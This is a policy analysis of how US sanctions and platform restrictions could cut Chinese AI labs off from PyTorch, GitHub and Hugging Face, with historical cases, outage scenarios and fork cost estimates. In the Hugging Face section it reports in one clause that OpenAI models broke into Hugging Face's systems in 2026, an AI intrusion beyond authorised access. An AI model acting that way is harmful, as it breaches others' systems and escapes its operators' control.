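Serge Semin, one of those removed, objected to the reasoning and complained in a farewell message that Kroah-Hartman had bypassed the usual public review and had not warned the people affected. When a senior maintainer advised him to talk to his company's lawyer, Semin replied that he had been working on Linux as a volunteer for more than a year and had no such lawyer. His case shows that a rule about employers can be hard to apply to open-source developers, who may change jobs or contribute in their free time. Russia's digital ministry called the removals discriminatory and proposed building a separate Linux community with other countries.

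In January 2025, the Linux Foundation published general guidance on OFAC sanctions, warning developers that the rules can apply to open-source work even when no money changes hands. It considered one-way contact, such as reading an unsolicited patch from a sanctioned organisation, less risky than two-way contact, such as suggesting improvements to the patch's author. This distinction is hard to follow in practice because maintainers rarely accept a substantial change without discussing it.

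The removed developers lost their official responsibility for parts of the kernel. Contributors use the list to decide whom to ask for a review, so the developers also lost much of their influence over other people's changes. But the project kept their code, and they could still download, use and modify Linux under its licence, read the public mailing lists and, in principle, send patches.

In March 2023 Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, told a developer at Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip designer, that he was not comfortable accepting patches from the company or for its hardware. He asked the company to stop sending networking contributions until further notice. Baikal could still add the code to its own copies of Linux, but other users would not receive it automatically, and Baikal's engineers would have to update it themselves.

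The Linux Foundation is also the parent of the PyTorch Foundation, so it would probably respond in much the same way if OFAC put Huawei on its main sanctions list. The Entity List has not had this effect. Huawei's engineers were still on the kernel's list of maintainers in October 2024, five years after BIS listed the company. The Linux case is therefore good evidence of how a Treasury sanction could affect Chinese contributors, but not of how BIS has affected them so far.

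### Four degrees of exclusion

A company can lose its membership of the foundation while its engineers keep their roles in the project. It can also lose those roles and still use the software. The consequences for a company like Huawei would be quite different:

| Exclusion from | What the company would lose | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Its board vote, private meetings and early information | Contribute code, and have employees serve as maintainers |
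| Maintainership | Its employees' authority to approve changes | Propose changes and join public discussions |
| Contributing | The chance to fix the main version or add features to it | Read, copy and adapt every public release |
| Use | Access to official downloads | Run existing copies and get new releases elsewhere |

The foundation could end a company's membership fairly easily, but the loss would be mainly political. Huawei would no longer help decide the budget or choose officers, and would find it harder to present Ascend as a normal part of the PyTorch ecosystem. Since the board does not manage the code, torch_npu would still work as before.

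Losing maintainers would have a larger technical effect, especially in the small areas that matter to Chinese chipmakers. PyTorch's published rules do not list nationality or sanctions as grounds for removal, but they let core maintainers remove someone if other information makes that person unfit for the role. Sanctions law would also override the project's rules. The Linux removals showed that lawyers can require such a decision before the project has worked out how to explain it.

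A ban on contributions would be the most damaging exclusion that an American project could realistically enforce. Huawei would have to maintain its fixes separately and adapt them to every new release. Huawei can publish the code under an open licence, so someone else could submit it. Under OFAC sanctions, however, a cautious maintainer might treat that as an indirect exchange with Huawei. The ban would also deprive other users of Chinese improvements.

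The foundation has little power to stop anyone from using PyTorch, since a company it blocked could get the same release from someone else. Even the kernel developers who lost their positions because of sanctions could still use Linux.

### JAX and Megatron-LM

PyTorch's shared governance makes it more complicated to exclude Chinese companies suddenly than it would be at a project led by one company. Google leads JAX, a framework many of its researchers use, and NVIDIA leads Megatron-LM, a library that splits training across chips. Both projects publish their code under permissive licences and accept outside contributions. But no Chinese company has a vote in either, and Google or NVIDIA could stop accepting Chinese companies' contributions without consulting anyone.

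Each company could also keep its next version private. The government would then find that version much easier to control. In 2025, for example, BIS controlled chip-design software by writing to the three main suppliers. Making PyTorch's next version private would involve the board, the Linux Foundation and maintainers who work for several companies, and any of them could object in public.

Chipmakers can connect their own hardware to JAX through an interface called PJRT, much as they connect it to PyTorch through PrivateUse1. Google has to keep PJRT reasonably stable because other American companies use it. Huawei has less protection with Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA wrote to train models on NVIDIA chips. Huawei's MindSpeed adapts Megatron-LM to Huawei's competing chips, so NVIDIA has no commercial reason to warn Huawei about changes or avoid breaking MindSpeed.

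NVIDIA has a good reason to keep Megatron-LM open, since free software for large training runs helps it sell chips. If it closed the next version, Huawei could keep developing the last public one. Labs could also write their own replacement, as DeepSeek did with HAI-LLM, though few have engineers with as much experience of large training runs as DeepSeek's.

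## What happens when GitHub or Hugging Face restricts access

PyTorch's developers work on GitHub, so Microsoft, which owns the site, could shut a Chinese lab out of the project even if the PyTorch Foundation wanted the lab to stay. GitHub has limited or closed accounts several times to comply with American sanctions. None of those sanctions covered China as a whole, but the cases are the best available guide to what users lose, how much warning they get and how long a restriction lasts.

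### Iran, Syria and Crimea

On 25 July 2019, developer Hamed Saeedi wrote on Twitter that GitHub had blocked his account. For many people, this was the first sign that the company would enforce its terms of service against users in sanctioned countries, according to *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*. Three days later Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, confirmed new restrictions on private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. He said public repositories would stay open to developers everywhere. GeekWire reported that GitHub also limited its services in Cuba and North Korea.

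Tech Monitor described developers who unexpectedly lost access to months of work. It also quoted a user who said GitHub Pages, which turns a repository into a website, had stopped working even for public projects. Others could not delete their own public repositories. So the restrictions affected public projects more than Friedman's statement suggested.

That September, GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) said that the company restricted people it believed to be in sanctioned places, whatever their nationality, and that they could appeal. Users who had lost access to a private repository could see its contents again by making it public. According to GitHub's current trade-control page, only free individual accounts can do this, for personal and non-commercial purposes, and users can't reverse the change. A restricted company could not get its private code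 back from GitHub, though its engineers would normally have copies on their own machines.

Paying customers can also lose more than others. In sanctioned regions where GitHub has no licence to offer its full service, it may make the public repositories of organisations with paid accounts read-only, while organisations with free accounts keep full use of theirs. If the United States placed similar sanctions on China, a lab that paid for GitHub could be worse off than a volunteer project with a free account.

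The restrictions on Iran lasted about 18 months. In January 2021, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it had a US government licence to offer Iranians all its services, private and public, free and paid. Friedman said GitHub was removing every restriction on Iranian developers and seeking similar licences for Crimea and Syria, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021). GitHub's list of sanctioned places no longer includes Syria, and it does not include China. Most of GitHub's services are available in Cuba, but North Koreans still have no access.

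### How restricted developers responded

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of these restrictions. It covers 156,493 user profiles and about 41 million contributions from four restricted places (Iran, Crimea, Cuba and Syria) and four unrestricted ones (Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong). The researchers then examined 5,743 Iranian users, excluding anyone who registered after 2019. Of these, 3,748 contributed both during and after the restrictions. About 34% stopped when the restrictions began, and all but 4% of them later came back.

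The researchers' sampling method almost guaranteed a high rate of return to GitHub. They excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022, so the sample missed most developers who left GitHub for good in 2019. They also took locations from users' profiles, and restricted users had good reason to change the location they listed.

Fan and colleagues write that the 3,748 users who carried on found a way to contribute despite the sanctions, and that it isn't clear how. Many of them may have kept working in public repositories, which GitHub had left open. The study can't show whether they did, because it has only a yearly total for each user. The 2019 totals also combine more than six months of normal activity with activity after the restrictions began.

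The comparison between countries is no clearer. The average relative change in Iranian users' activity was 152% in 2019 and 260% in 2020, when the restrictions applied all year. The 2020 figure was higher in all four unrestricted places, at between 349% and 509%, but Iran had also been behind all four in 2018, before the restrictions. The figure for Crimea, which rests on only 200 people, jumped from 3% in 2019 to 625% in 2020. The study is reasonable evidence that many developers keep contributing when they lose only private and paid services, but we can't tell from it how much work the restrictions prevented.

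A more recent study of China, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), measures how often people forked GitHub repositories in the weeks around four American policy changes, including the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023. It compares language-model repositories with others. None of the four changes restricted anyone's GitHub account, so the study doesn't measure the effect of losing access. It also separates Chinese forks from American ones by the hour of the day, counting every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which hour 17 is early afternoon in New York, so the Chinese count probably includes many American forks.

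### The Russian suspensions of 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, GitHub suspended the accounts of some Russian developers, reportedly because the developers had links to organisations under American sanctions. Squires (2022) described the effect on other people's work in *GitHub suspending Russian accounts*. He had just become a lead maintainer of Quick and Nimble, two projects popular with Apple developers, and was writing notes for a new version when he noticed contributions were missing.

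Everything the suspended users had written on the site had disappeared, including their bug reports, comments, and pull requests (proposed code changes and the discussion of them). One of the missing pull requests was for a critical bug fix. The code survived because Git keeps its own history of changes. But when another maintainer, Rachel Brindle, fixed a later bug, she could not be sure what the original author had intended, because the pull request that introduced the bug was gone.

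GitHub restored the missing material by 21 April. A senior employee told Squires that the company had only one tool for suspending accounts, built for spammers, whose activity it usually wants to remove entirely. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) treats the lack of warning to the maintainers as a bigger problem. It also describes how the database company MongoDB stopped selling software and cloud services to customers in Russia and Belarus.

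It is hard to say how much the suspensions reduced Russian contributions overall, because emigration and the war affected the same people in the same months. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2022) compared Russian developers' profiles in June and November 2022 with their locations in early 2021, but its subject is how many left the country.

The Russian case shows what American PyTorch developers could lose if GitHub suspended Huawei's engineers. Those engineers have reviewed and discussed changes to PyTorch for years, and the reasons for many of those changes are recorded only in GitHub's database. GitHub now knows how to keep such material when it suspends someone, so the same accidental loss is less likely. But the suspended engineers still couldn't answer questions about their old work.

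### Tornado Cash

GitHub imposed its strictest restriction in August 2022, when it took down all the code for Tornado Cash, a set of open-source programs that pool many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't trace who paid whom. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, had put Tornado Cash on its main list on 8 August. North Korean hackers had used the programs to launder stolen money.

The following month the Treasury clarified that people could still share and read the code. GitHub then restored it in "read-only" mode, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. Anyone could copy the programs, but the developers could not update them on the site. For several weeks GitHub had blocked more than the Treasury thought necessary, much as the engineering association IEEE had done with Huawei's reviewers in 2019.

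Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour. In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash had permanently given up the power to change at least 20 of its smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Willett (2024), writing for the court in *Van Loon v. TREA*, held that OFAC had no power to block these contracts because nobody could own or control them, so they were not the property of any foreign person or organisation.

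The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and told the trial court that this made the case moot, giving no other reason (U.S. Department of Justice, *Notice*, 2025). One of the developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*). The appeals court had left open whether OFAC could treat Tornado Cash as an organisation (Paul Hastings, *A Whirlwind of Change*).

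A Chinese lab could not expect much help from this decision, because a lab is an organisation, it can change its repositories whenever it likes, and its GitHub account is a service provided by an American company. The Treasury's clarification would be more useful, since the same reasoning would let GitHub keep a lab's published code online for others to read. But the lab would have no account, so it could not update that copy. Tornado Cash spent more than two and a half years on the list, and a training library that went without updates for that long would be badly out of date.

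### Nineteen hours in April 2025

On 13 April 2025, people in China who were not logged in to GitHub began to see "Forbidden" messages. The website of pyvideotrans, a video translation tool, reported that these users could barely open the homepage and that almost every other page failed. Many users thought GitHub had started blocking China deliberately.

GitHub (2025) attributed the failure to a configuration change "with unintended impact" and reversed the change after almost 19 hours. It said that logged-in users were unaffected and that no more than 4% of requests from logged-out visitors in China had failed. That figure seems low given the complaints, but both accounts could be accurate if the change completely blocked some Chinese networks and did not affect most others. GitHub did not publish enough detail to check this.

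The Chinese incident was probably a mistake, because GitHub made a similar one two days later. Another badly targeted change shut out logged-out users of Safari, Apple's web browser, for 71 minutes, and about 6.6 million requests failed. GitHub (2025) explained that it had been trying to improve how the site handled sudden surges in traffic. Still, the Chinese incident suggests how quickly the company could block part of a country if it had to, since it would not need to write any new software.

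### China's own block on Hugging Face

China's own government has cut its developers off from foreign platforms for much longer. Chinese censors blocked GitHub for a few days in January 2013 and have kept Hugging Face largely out of reach since 2023. Users in China were complaining about connection problems with Hugging Face by May 2023. Kevin Xu, a former GitHub employee, noticed the block in September, and in October an anonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk reported that the site was inaccessible from China without a virtual private network (L-Squared, *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*). Hugging Face then confirmed "regrettable accessibility issues" and said it could do little about government regulations (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*).

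The Chinese government has not explained the decision. GFWeb, a project that records when China blocks websites, tracks Hugging Face among other AI sites (Chiu, 2024). Its data suggest that the censors were mainly interested in tools that generate content, such as images and video. Hugging Face hosts many such tools, so the government may have wanted to control what the public could create and see rather than protect Chinese competitors. The block appears to continue. Posts in *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, on Hugging Face's forum, say that a separate address for trying out models has also stopped working in China, though these are users' reports and not measurements.

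Xu, in *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI*, listed the loss of Hugging Face and its datasets as one reason this might happen. Three years later, Chinese models account for 41% of the site's downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). The block may have harmed Chinese labs, but it has not prevented them from becoming some of the world's most important publishers of open models.

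Chinese labs may still need foreign platforms. They publish on Hugging Face, so at least some of their staff must still be able to reach it. The block made the site hard to use for students and small companies, but they could get popular models from Chinese services, and much of what those services offered had first appeared abroad. The labs could also still get PyTorch and other training software from GitHub and PyPI. Their success therefore suggests that a country can develop strong models without giving its public easy access to Hugging Face. It doesn't show what would happen if the labs themselves lost access to the site, or if updates to their training software stopped.

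The 41% figure is a sign that Chinese labs depend on a single American company to reach much of their foreign audience. They would lose that audience if the company closed their accounts, even if every engineer in China had all the software they needed.

### Listed organisations and the platforms' terms

The Entity List has so far had little effect on public hosting. Huawei's mirror of torch_npu is still on GitHub. Zhipu published its GLM-4.5 model on both GitHub and Hugging Face in July 2025, six months after BIS listed the company. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, to the list in March 2025, and the academy was still on Hugging Face that June, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 23*.

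GitHub's terms require users to obey American export and sanctions law. Its trade-control page says that organisations on OFAC's main list, and "other denied or blocked parties", may lose access wherever they are. Organisations that GitHub identifies as blocked parties lose every feature, not only private repositories. The page doesn't mention the Entity List by name. GitHub apparently doesn't consider an Entity List designation a reason to stop hosting public code, though the wording would let it become stricter without changing its terms.

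GitHub also sells GitHub Enterprise Server, a version that customers install on their own machines, which it treats as covered by the EAR. Most Chinese companies can buy it without an export licence, but Zhipu would need one because it is a listed lab.

In September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would continue to support open models "from every model builder" and would not require anyone to use NVIDIA's chips. The deal increases the risks for China's open-source developers, according to TMTPost's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*.

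Hugging Face was already subject to American law, so the sale would not create a new legal danger. The bigger change would be in the owner's interests. NVIDIA needs the US government's permission to sell its better chips in China, so officials can pressure it informally, and it competes with Huawei. But free Chinese models give people a reason to buy NVIDIA's chips. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also has practical reasons to keep Chinese models available. A Chinese model helped the company respond after OpenAI models broke into its systems in 2026, and he said that banning Americans from using such models would be a serious mistake (Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026) carried the remarks from Chinese state radio).

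Beijing could reduce the labs' presence on these sites before Washington does. China's Ministry of Commerce spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters.

### A day, a month and a year without access

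The table estimates what would happen if GitHub, Hugging Face and PyPI all closed a large Chinese lab's accounts and blocked its network on the same morning, perhaps because OFAC had put the lab on its main sanctions list. It assumes the lab had made no special preparations. No large Chinese lab has lost all of these services at once, and none of the cases above involved PyPI, so the estimates are based on how the services work and what happened to other users.

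| | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Engineers work from copies on their own machines | The lab has moved its repositories to another host | Its versions differ more and more from the originals |
| Issue discussions | The lab can't read or answer them on GitHub | It has started again elsewhere, without much of the history | It has little influence on foreign projects |
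| Automated tests | Tests that rely on GitHub stop | The lab runs most of them itself | Changes in foreign projects break its code more often |
| Package downloads | Some new installations fail | Engineers use stored copies or another source | Some packages are old and may have known security flaws |
| Foreign users | Existing copies of its models still work | Other people have republished the popular models | New models reach fewer people, especially in the United States |

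The lab's most valuable work would probably continue on the first day, because a training run already under way has all its software installed and does not need GitHub or PyPI to finish. Most of the immediate trouble would be in preparing new machines and testing new code. Engineers would have to find and replace every American web address in the lab's automated systems, which is tedious but well understood.

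Code is the easiest thing to recover because Git normally gives each developer the project's full history, but GitHub keeps issues and pull requests in its own database. DeepSeek, for example, publishes DeepEP on GitHub, where outsiders can report faults and propose changes. If DeepSeek had never exported those discussions, it could lose the explanations of why engineers wrote code in a particular way, which would affect new employees most. Quick's maintainers lost such explanations in 2022.

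A lab that lost access to GitHub would need longer to replace its automated tests than its code. Many projects use GitHub Actions, which runs tests whenever somebody proposes a change. The instructions for these tests are in GitHub's own format, so the lab would have to adapt them to another system, which might take a few weeks for a lab with hundreds of engineers. The lab could not replace the tests that other projects, such as PyTorch, run on their own code.

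By the end of the year, the effect would depend on how widely the restrictions applied. If they covered only one lab, its engineers could still get new versions of public software from other people in China. Restrictions on the whole country might also stop updates to the Chinese copies of PyPI. The lab could manage for a while with old versions of the software, but new versions of tools such as DeepEP might not run on them.

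Foreign users would be the hardest to win back. The lab's existing models would remain available, since their licences usually let other people republish them. The Chinese model that Hugging Face used after its break-in, for example, was a version that NVIDIA had modified and distributed. But the lab would lose its official pages, download counts and usual way of hearing from users, and would have to persuade people to look for its next model somewhere else. Many American companies would not look for it. If the lab was on OFAC's main list, their lawyers would worry about any contact with it, including a bug report.

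## Whether Gitee, OpenAtom and forks could take over

Chinese labs that lost access to GitHub and the PyTorch project would need somewhere to host their code, an organisation that competing companies trusted to run shared projects, and engineers to keep improving the software. China already has code-hosting sites, a national open-source foundation and two large training frameworks. The hosting sites could take over soonest, because storing code takes far less labour and skill than developing it.

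### Gitee and the government

Open Source China (OSChina), based in Shenzhen, has run the code-hosting site Gitee since about 2013. In July 2020 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) chose Gitee as the basis for an independent national platform, which South China Morning Post's *China pins its hopes on Gitee* called the country's "plan B". OSChina led the winning group of ten organisations, which included Huawei and several universities. Interconnected's *Can You Nationalize Open Source*, a blog post about the decision, described Gitee as "really the only game in town".

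Gitee had more than 5 million developers in 2020, according to CnTechPost's *China builds code hosting platform with Gitee to replace GitHub*. By 2026 it had about 14 million users, while GitHub had 150 million, according to China Policy's *Institutionalising open source*.

In May 2022 Gitee announced it would temporarily close its public repositories to review them. From then on, reviewers would check every new open-source repository by hand before it became public, according to South China Morning Post's *Gitee, China’s answer to GitHub, to review all code*. Gitee told users, "We didn't have a choice." Many people assumed the government had ordered the review, according to Open Source For You's *How Censoring Open Source Coders In China Could Backfire*.

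A lab that moved from GitHub to Gitee would therefore escape American sanctions but become more exposed to Chinese censorship. China Policy reports that the internet regulator's campaigns to clean up online content now cover open-source communities. Hosts can be penalized if they don't verify users' identities or promptly remove problematic datasets and models. Censors have little reason to object to a matrix multiplication library, but a host that has to check everything may still delay its release.

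### GitCode, AtomGit and the mirrors

Some important projects now use newer sites. Huawei's cloud division and CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, launched GitCode in September 2023. A company in Chongqing operates it. The developers of the database openGauss moved their work from Gitee to GitCode and kept the old repositories as read-only copies, according to their announcement.

In October 2025 GitCode began merging with AtomGit, the Chinese OpenAtom Foundation's platform, so that one account would work on both. AtomGit's partners include Alibaba Cloud, Beihang University and a research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. AtomGit had 1.6 million developers and aimed for ten times as many within three years, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025).

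Moving an active project is harder than copying its code. After the developers of openEuler, a Linux-based operating system for servers, moved to AtomGit, the site showed some pull requests as accepted although their changes had never reached the source code. The team had to reopen them and merge them again, and five conflicted with newer code, according to openEuler (2026). A week later, openEuler reported that engineers had renumbered out-of-order old issues and that AtomGit now accepted French phone numbers. AtomGit's developers had evidently designed it mainly for people in China.

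GitCode also keeps copies of more than 2 million GitHub projects and updates them around the clock, according to its *About Us* page. It claims to have all of GitHub's highly rated projects.

A project's original developers may not follow when its code is copied to another site. The GitHub user ssp97 objected that GitCode had copied several of his repositories, with their issues and pull requests, without telling him, and he refused to answer questions there. A critic of Gitee, quoted in St. Cloud State University's *GitHub China Gitee* (2022), argued that code copied to a site where nobody improves it is "dead open source". That is a serious problem for a project's future, but a lab can still train a model with a copy that nobody improves.

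Alibaba's ModelScope hosts about 170,000 finished models, less than a tenth of the number on Hugging Face. Many Chinese developers rely on university mirrors for software packages, such as the one a student association runs at Tsinghua. These mirrors can also become unavailable, as several universities' mirrors of Docker, a service that distributes programs bundled with everything they need to run, did in June 2024. Many developers switched to copies kept by the Chinese company DaoCloud, according to *OSS Data Analytics*, an annual survey by the volunteer association Kaiyuanshe. Kaiyuanshe attributes the loss to a block but doesn't identify who imposed it.

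China's hosts could thus store all the code a lab needs, provided the lab or a mirror had copied it before the cut-off.

### Accounts and active developers

The number of registered accounts is a poor guide to how many people could take over the work. Chen and Jiang's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* puts the number of developers in China at just over 12 million, fewer than Gitee's users. GitCode advertises 52 million users because CSDN has that many accounts. Many of these accounts must belong to people who rarely or never write software, or who have more than one account.

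Estimates of active open-source developers are much lower, and they differ. Chen and Jiang count about 4 million in China. Jiang's *China tops India, US and EU in growing pool of open-source developers* gives an estimate of 2.2 million for 2024 from Ke Meng of the research group OSS Compass. Neither figure shows how many of these developers could work on a compiler or a communication library.

Activity figures also need care. Kaiyuanshe compared the 30,000 most active repositories on each site and found far more activity on GitHub than on Gitee. Comments on proposed changes made up 75.6% of the activity it counted on Gitee in 2024, and new proposals only about 5%. Most of those comments probably come from automated checks, as Kaiyuanshe says at one point, though elsewhere it suggests that they reflect users' close attention to quality.

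Chinese developers are more prominent in AI software. Chen and Jiang described a study of 114 open-source projects related to large language models, most of which began after October 2022. Among contributors whose location the researchers knew, developers in China made 18.7% of the contributions and those in the United States made 37.4%. Chen and Jiang also put China's share of work on infrastructure and user interfaces at more than 60%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the overall 18.7%, and may be the combined share of China and the United States.

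### The OpenAtom Foundation

A shared project needs an organisation to own its name, pay for its servers and settle disputes. In China this would probably be the OpenAtom Foundation. MIIT and five companies (Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Inspur) began planning it in June 2019, a month after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, according to 河套网's *Shenzhen OpenAtom Open Source Technology Service Center* (2021). MIIT approved the plan that December, the Ministry of Civil Affairs approved it in January 2020, and the foundation was registered on 12 June 2020.

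The government still has close ties to the foundation. The foundation's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, was once MIIT's chief engineer, and its secretary-general, Cheng Xiaoming, was deputy director of the ministry's general office, according to OpenAtom Foundation's *About Us*. The four deputy chairs come from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and Inspur. The foundation lists Intel as a top-tier donor, but Intel has no seat on the board.

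A company that wants to give the foundation a project submits the project's files for review. A technical committee then decides whether to accept the project and, later, whether it is mature enough to "graduate". Most of the committee's members work for Chinese technology companies. The foundation has more than 50 graduated and developing projects, including operating systems, a database and software for robots.

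OpenAtom's supporters can point to openEuler, an operating system developed by Huawei. Huawei gave OpenAtom the system's code, trademarks and community infrastructure in 2021, hoping that outside developers would use it in their own products, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Donates Operating System to Chinese Tech Nonprofit* (2021). China Policy explains that companies and government offices worry about depending on software that one company controls, and that a foundation reduces this worry. OpenAtom also sits on the national standards committees that influence what state-owned companies can buy. openEuler's share of newly installed server operating systems in China rose from 50.2% in 2024 to 57.3% in 2025, though official pressure to buy domestic software probably contributed too.

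The foundation could also coordinate security. Its security committee, now chaired by Wu Jingzheng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, plans tools and standards for all its projects. If American maintainers stopped telling Chinese engineers about unannounced flaws, Chinese companies could use such a committee to share the flaws they found themselves.

Outside developers have reasons to be wary of OpenAtom. Its only two graduated projects, OpenHarmony and openEuler, came from Huawei, according to OpenAtom Foundation's *Open Source Projects*. The foundation may also be more involved in running its projects than the PyTorch Foundation, whose charter keeps the board out of technical management. The governance policy of openKylin (2025), a desktop operating system, describes the project as "incubated and operated by" OpenAtom.

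China Policy warns that heavy compliance requirements drive developers away, and that filing and evaluation rules burden individual developers and small firms most. It gives no figures for how many have left or never joined, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A PyTorch fork would test OpenAtom in a new way. Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba all design AI chips, and each would want the fork to work best with its own chips. Huawei could settle such disputes in openEuler and OpenHarmony because it had created both. In a PyTorch fork, OpenAtom would have to persuade companies to accept decisions that helped their competitors, and its ties to MIIT might help.

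### What a fork of PyTorch would cost

If new versions of PyTorch stay public, the engineers of a Chinese fork can keep copying them and only have to adapt them. Huawei does roughly this with its PyTorch extension, torch_npu. The estimate here is for a harder case, in which the fork receives no new code from PyTorch.

PyTorch's developers made 4,415 commits (recorded sets of changes) in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 17,660 a year, according to PyTorch Korea User Group's *오픈소스 AI의 미래를 이끌다*. A commit usually corresponds to one accepted pull request, though some commits only undo earlier ones.

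The release figures suggest a similar rate. Version 2.14 contained 2,995 commits from 487 contributors, according to PyTorch (2026), and the previous version had 3,328 from 526. PyTorch's schedules imply that developers split these two versions from the main code about nine weeks apart. At 2,995 commits every nine weeks, the annual total would be about 17,400.

The number of full-time engineers the fork needs is then:

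engineers = (changes per year × share the fork must match × working days per change) ÷ working days per year

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch changes per year | 17,660 | 17,660 |
| Share the fork must match | 25% | 100% |
| Working days per change, including review and testing | 2 | 3 |
| Working days per engineer per year | 220 | 220 |
| **Full-time engineers** | **40** | **241** |

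The number of changes comes from PyTorch's records, and the rest are assumptions. In the low case, the fork drops most experimental features and most work on NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple chips, but keeps up with security fixes and whatever labs need to train large models on Chinese chips. This would remove a lot of work. For example, the first three performance improvements in the version 2.14 announcement are all for Apple chips. In the high case, the fork matches the whole project's pace.

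The number of contributors offers a rough check. Many of the 487 people who worked on version 2.14 probably made only a few changes. If the average contributor spent a tenth of their working time on PyTorch, the total would equal about 49 full-time engineers, and if they spent half, about 244. These results are close to the low and high cases, but they also depend on guesses about how much time contributors spent.

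If each engineer cost $150,000 a year, the fork would cost about $6 million to $36 million, plus the computers for testing. Either Huawei or Alibaba could pay for that by itself, or they could split the cost with Cambricon and Ant Group, which are also members of the PyTorch Foundation. AI tools that write code might reduce the labour further.

Finding people with the right experience would be harder. The announcement of version 2.14 names the engineers behind each major feature. Tristan Rice of Meta wrote much of the new code that moves data between chips and lets a training run recover when a machine fails. Others work for Apple, NVIDIA, Intel, IBM and Hugging Face. A Chinese team could read everything these engineers had published, but it would have to make the next design decisions without them.

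The fork would also become less compatible with the original, so Chinese engineers would have to adapt programs that researchers abroad wrote for the newest American version before using them. The low case includes little time for this work. A small team could keep existing training systems working for years, but a lab that wanted to try new foreign methods quickly would need something closer to the high case.

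### What OpenHarmony required

China's best-known replacement for a foreign platform is OpenHarmony, the open-source core of Huawei's phone system, HarmonyOS. Huawei gave the code to OpenAtom after Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones in 2019. But Huawei didn't release a phone version of HarmonyOS that no longer ran Android apps until October 2024, more than five years after losing Google's apps.

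Companies close to Huawei did much of the work. Shenzhen Kaihong, whose chief executive previously led HarmonyOS development at Huawei, contributed more than 2.8 million lines of code, according to the OpenAtom Foundation. Chinasoft, an IT services company, delivered more than 600 components and contributed more code than any other company except Huawei.

Kaiyuanshe ranked OpenHarmony first in the world among open-source projects in 2024, ahead of Microsoft's Azure and .NET. The ranking measures how much developers collaborate, not the software's quality or number of users. It may also overstate human activity if it includes Gitee's automated comments. Still, OpenHarmony shows that Chinese companies can keep a very large project going for years when one of them urgently needs it.

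A PyTorch fork would start from a much better position than Huawei did, because it would be a complete, working framework on its first day and could run labs' existing programs. Huawei had to build a new system and then persuade thousands of companies to rewrite their apps for it.

Huawei could install HarmonyOS on every phone it sold, but no Chinese company can choose the framework that all the country's labs use. Phone buyers in China also mostly want Chinese apps, whereas AI researchers want to run code published around the world, most of which is written for PyTorch.

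openEuler is a closer comparison because it began with a copy of an existing open-source system, Linux. It shows that a Chinese version of a foreign project can become the most common choice at home. But its developers still draw on new versions of Linux, so they have not had to maintain the whole system alone.

### Switching to MindSpore or PaddlePaddle

A lab could also switch from PyTorch to a Chinese framework. According to China Policy, Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle each have about 11% of Chinese developers, while PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow together have about 64%. It considers the Chinese frameworks insurance for now rather than true substitutes.

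The lab would have to convert several kinds of code:

- the description of each model, because similar functions can have different names, arguments and default settings;
- the code that divides models and data among chips;
- the links between the framework and the lab's own kernels, including libraries such as DeepSeek's DeepEP, which requires PyTorch;
- saved models, if the lab wants to continue training them;
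- tools for loading data, finding errors and measuring results.

Some differences between PyTorch and PaddlePaddle are easy to miss. A basic neural network layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters, and the two frameworks store that table with its rows and columns swapped. If an engineer copies the parameters from one to the other without swapping the rows and columns, most layers will fail with an error. But if the table is square, the program will run normally and produce wrong results.

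Compatibility tools can do part of the conversion. PaConvert, from PaddlePaddle's developers, replaces PyTorch functions in a Python program with their PaddlePaddle equivalents and marks those it can't convert. MSAdapter gives MindSpore an interface that imitates PyTorch's, so a program written for PyTorch needs fewer changes. These tools mostly handle standard functions. They can't turn a kernel written for NVIDIA's chips into a fast one for Huawei's, and they don't guarantee a converted program will run as fast as the original.

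Engineers would then have to test the converted system. They could give the original and converted versions the same parameters and data, compare the results of a single training step, and train a small model on each to see whether the errors fell at the same rate. A university group with a standard model might finish in days. A lab like DeepSeek, which has built its own training framework on top of PyTorch, would have far more to convert and could need months.

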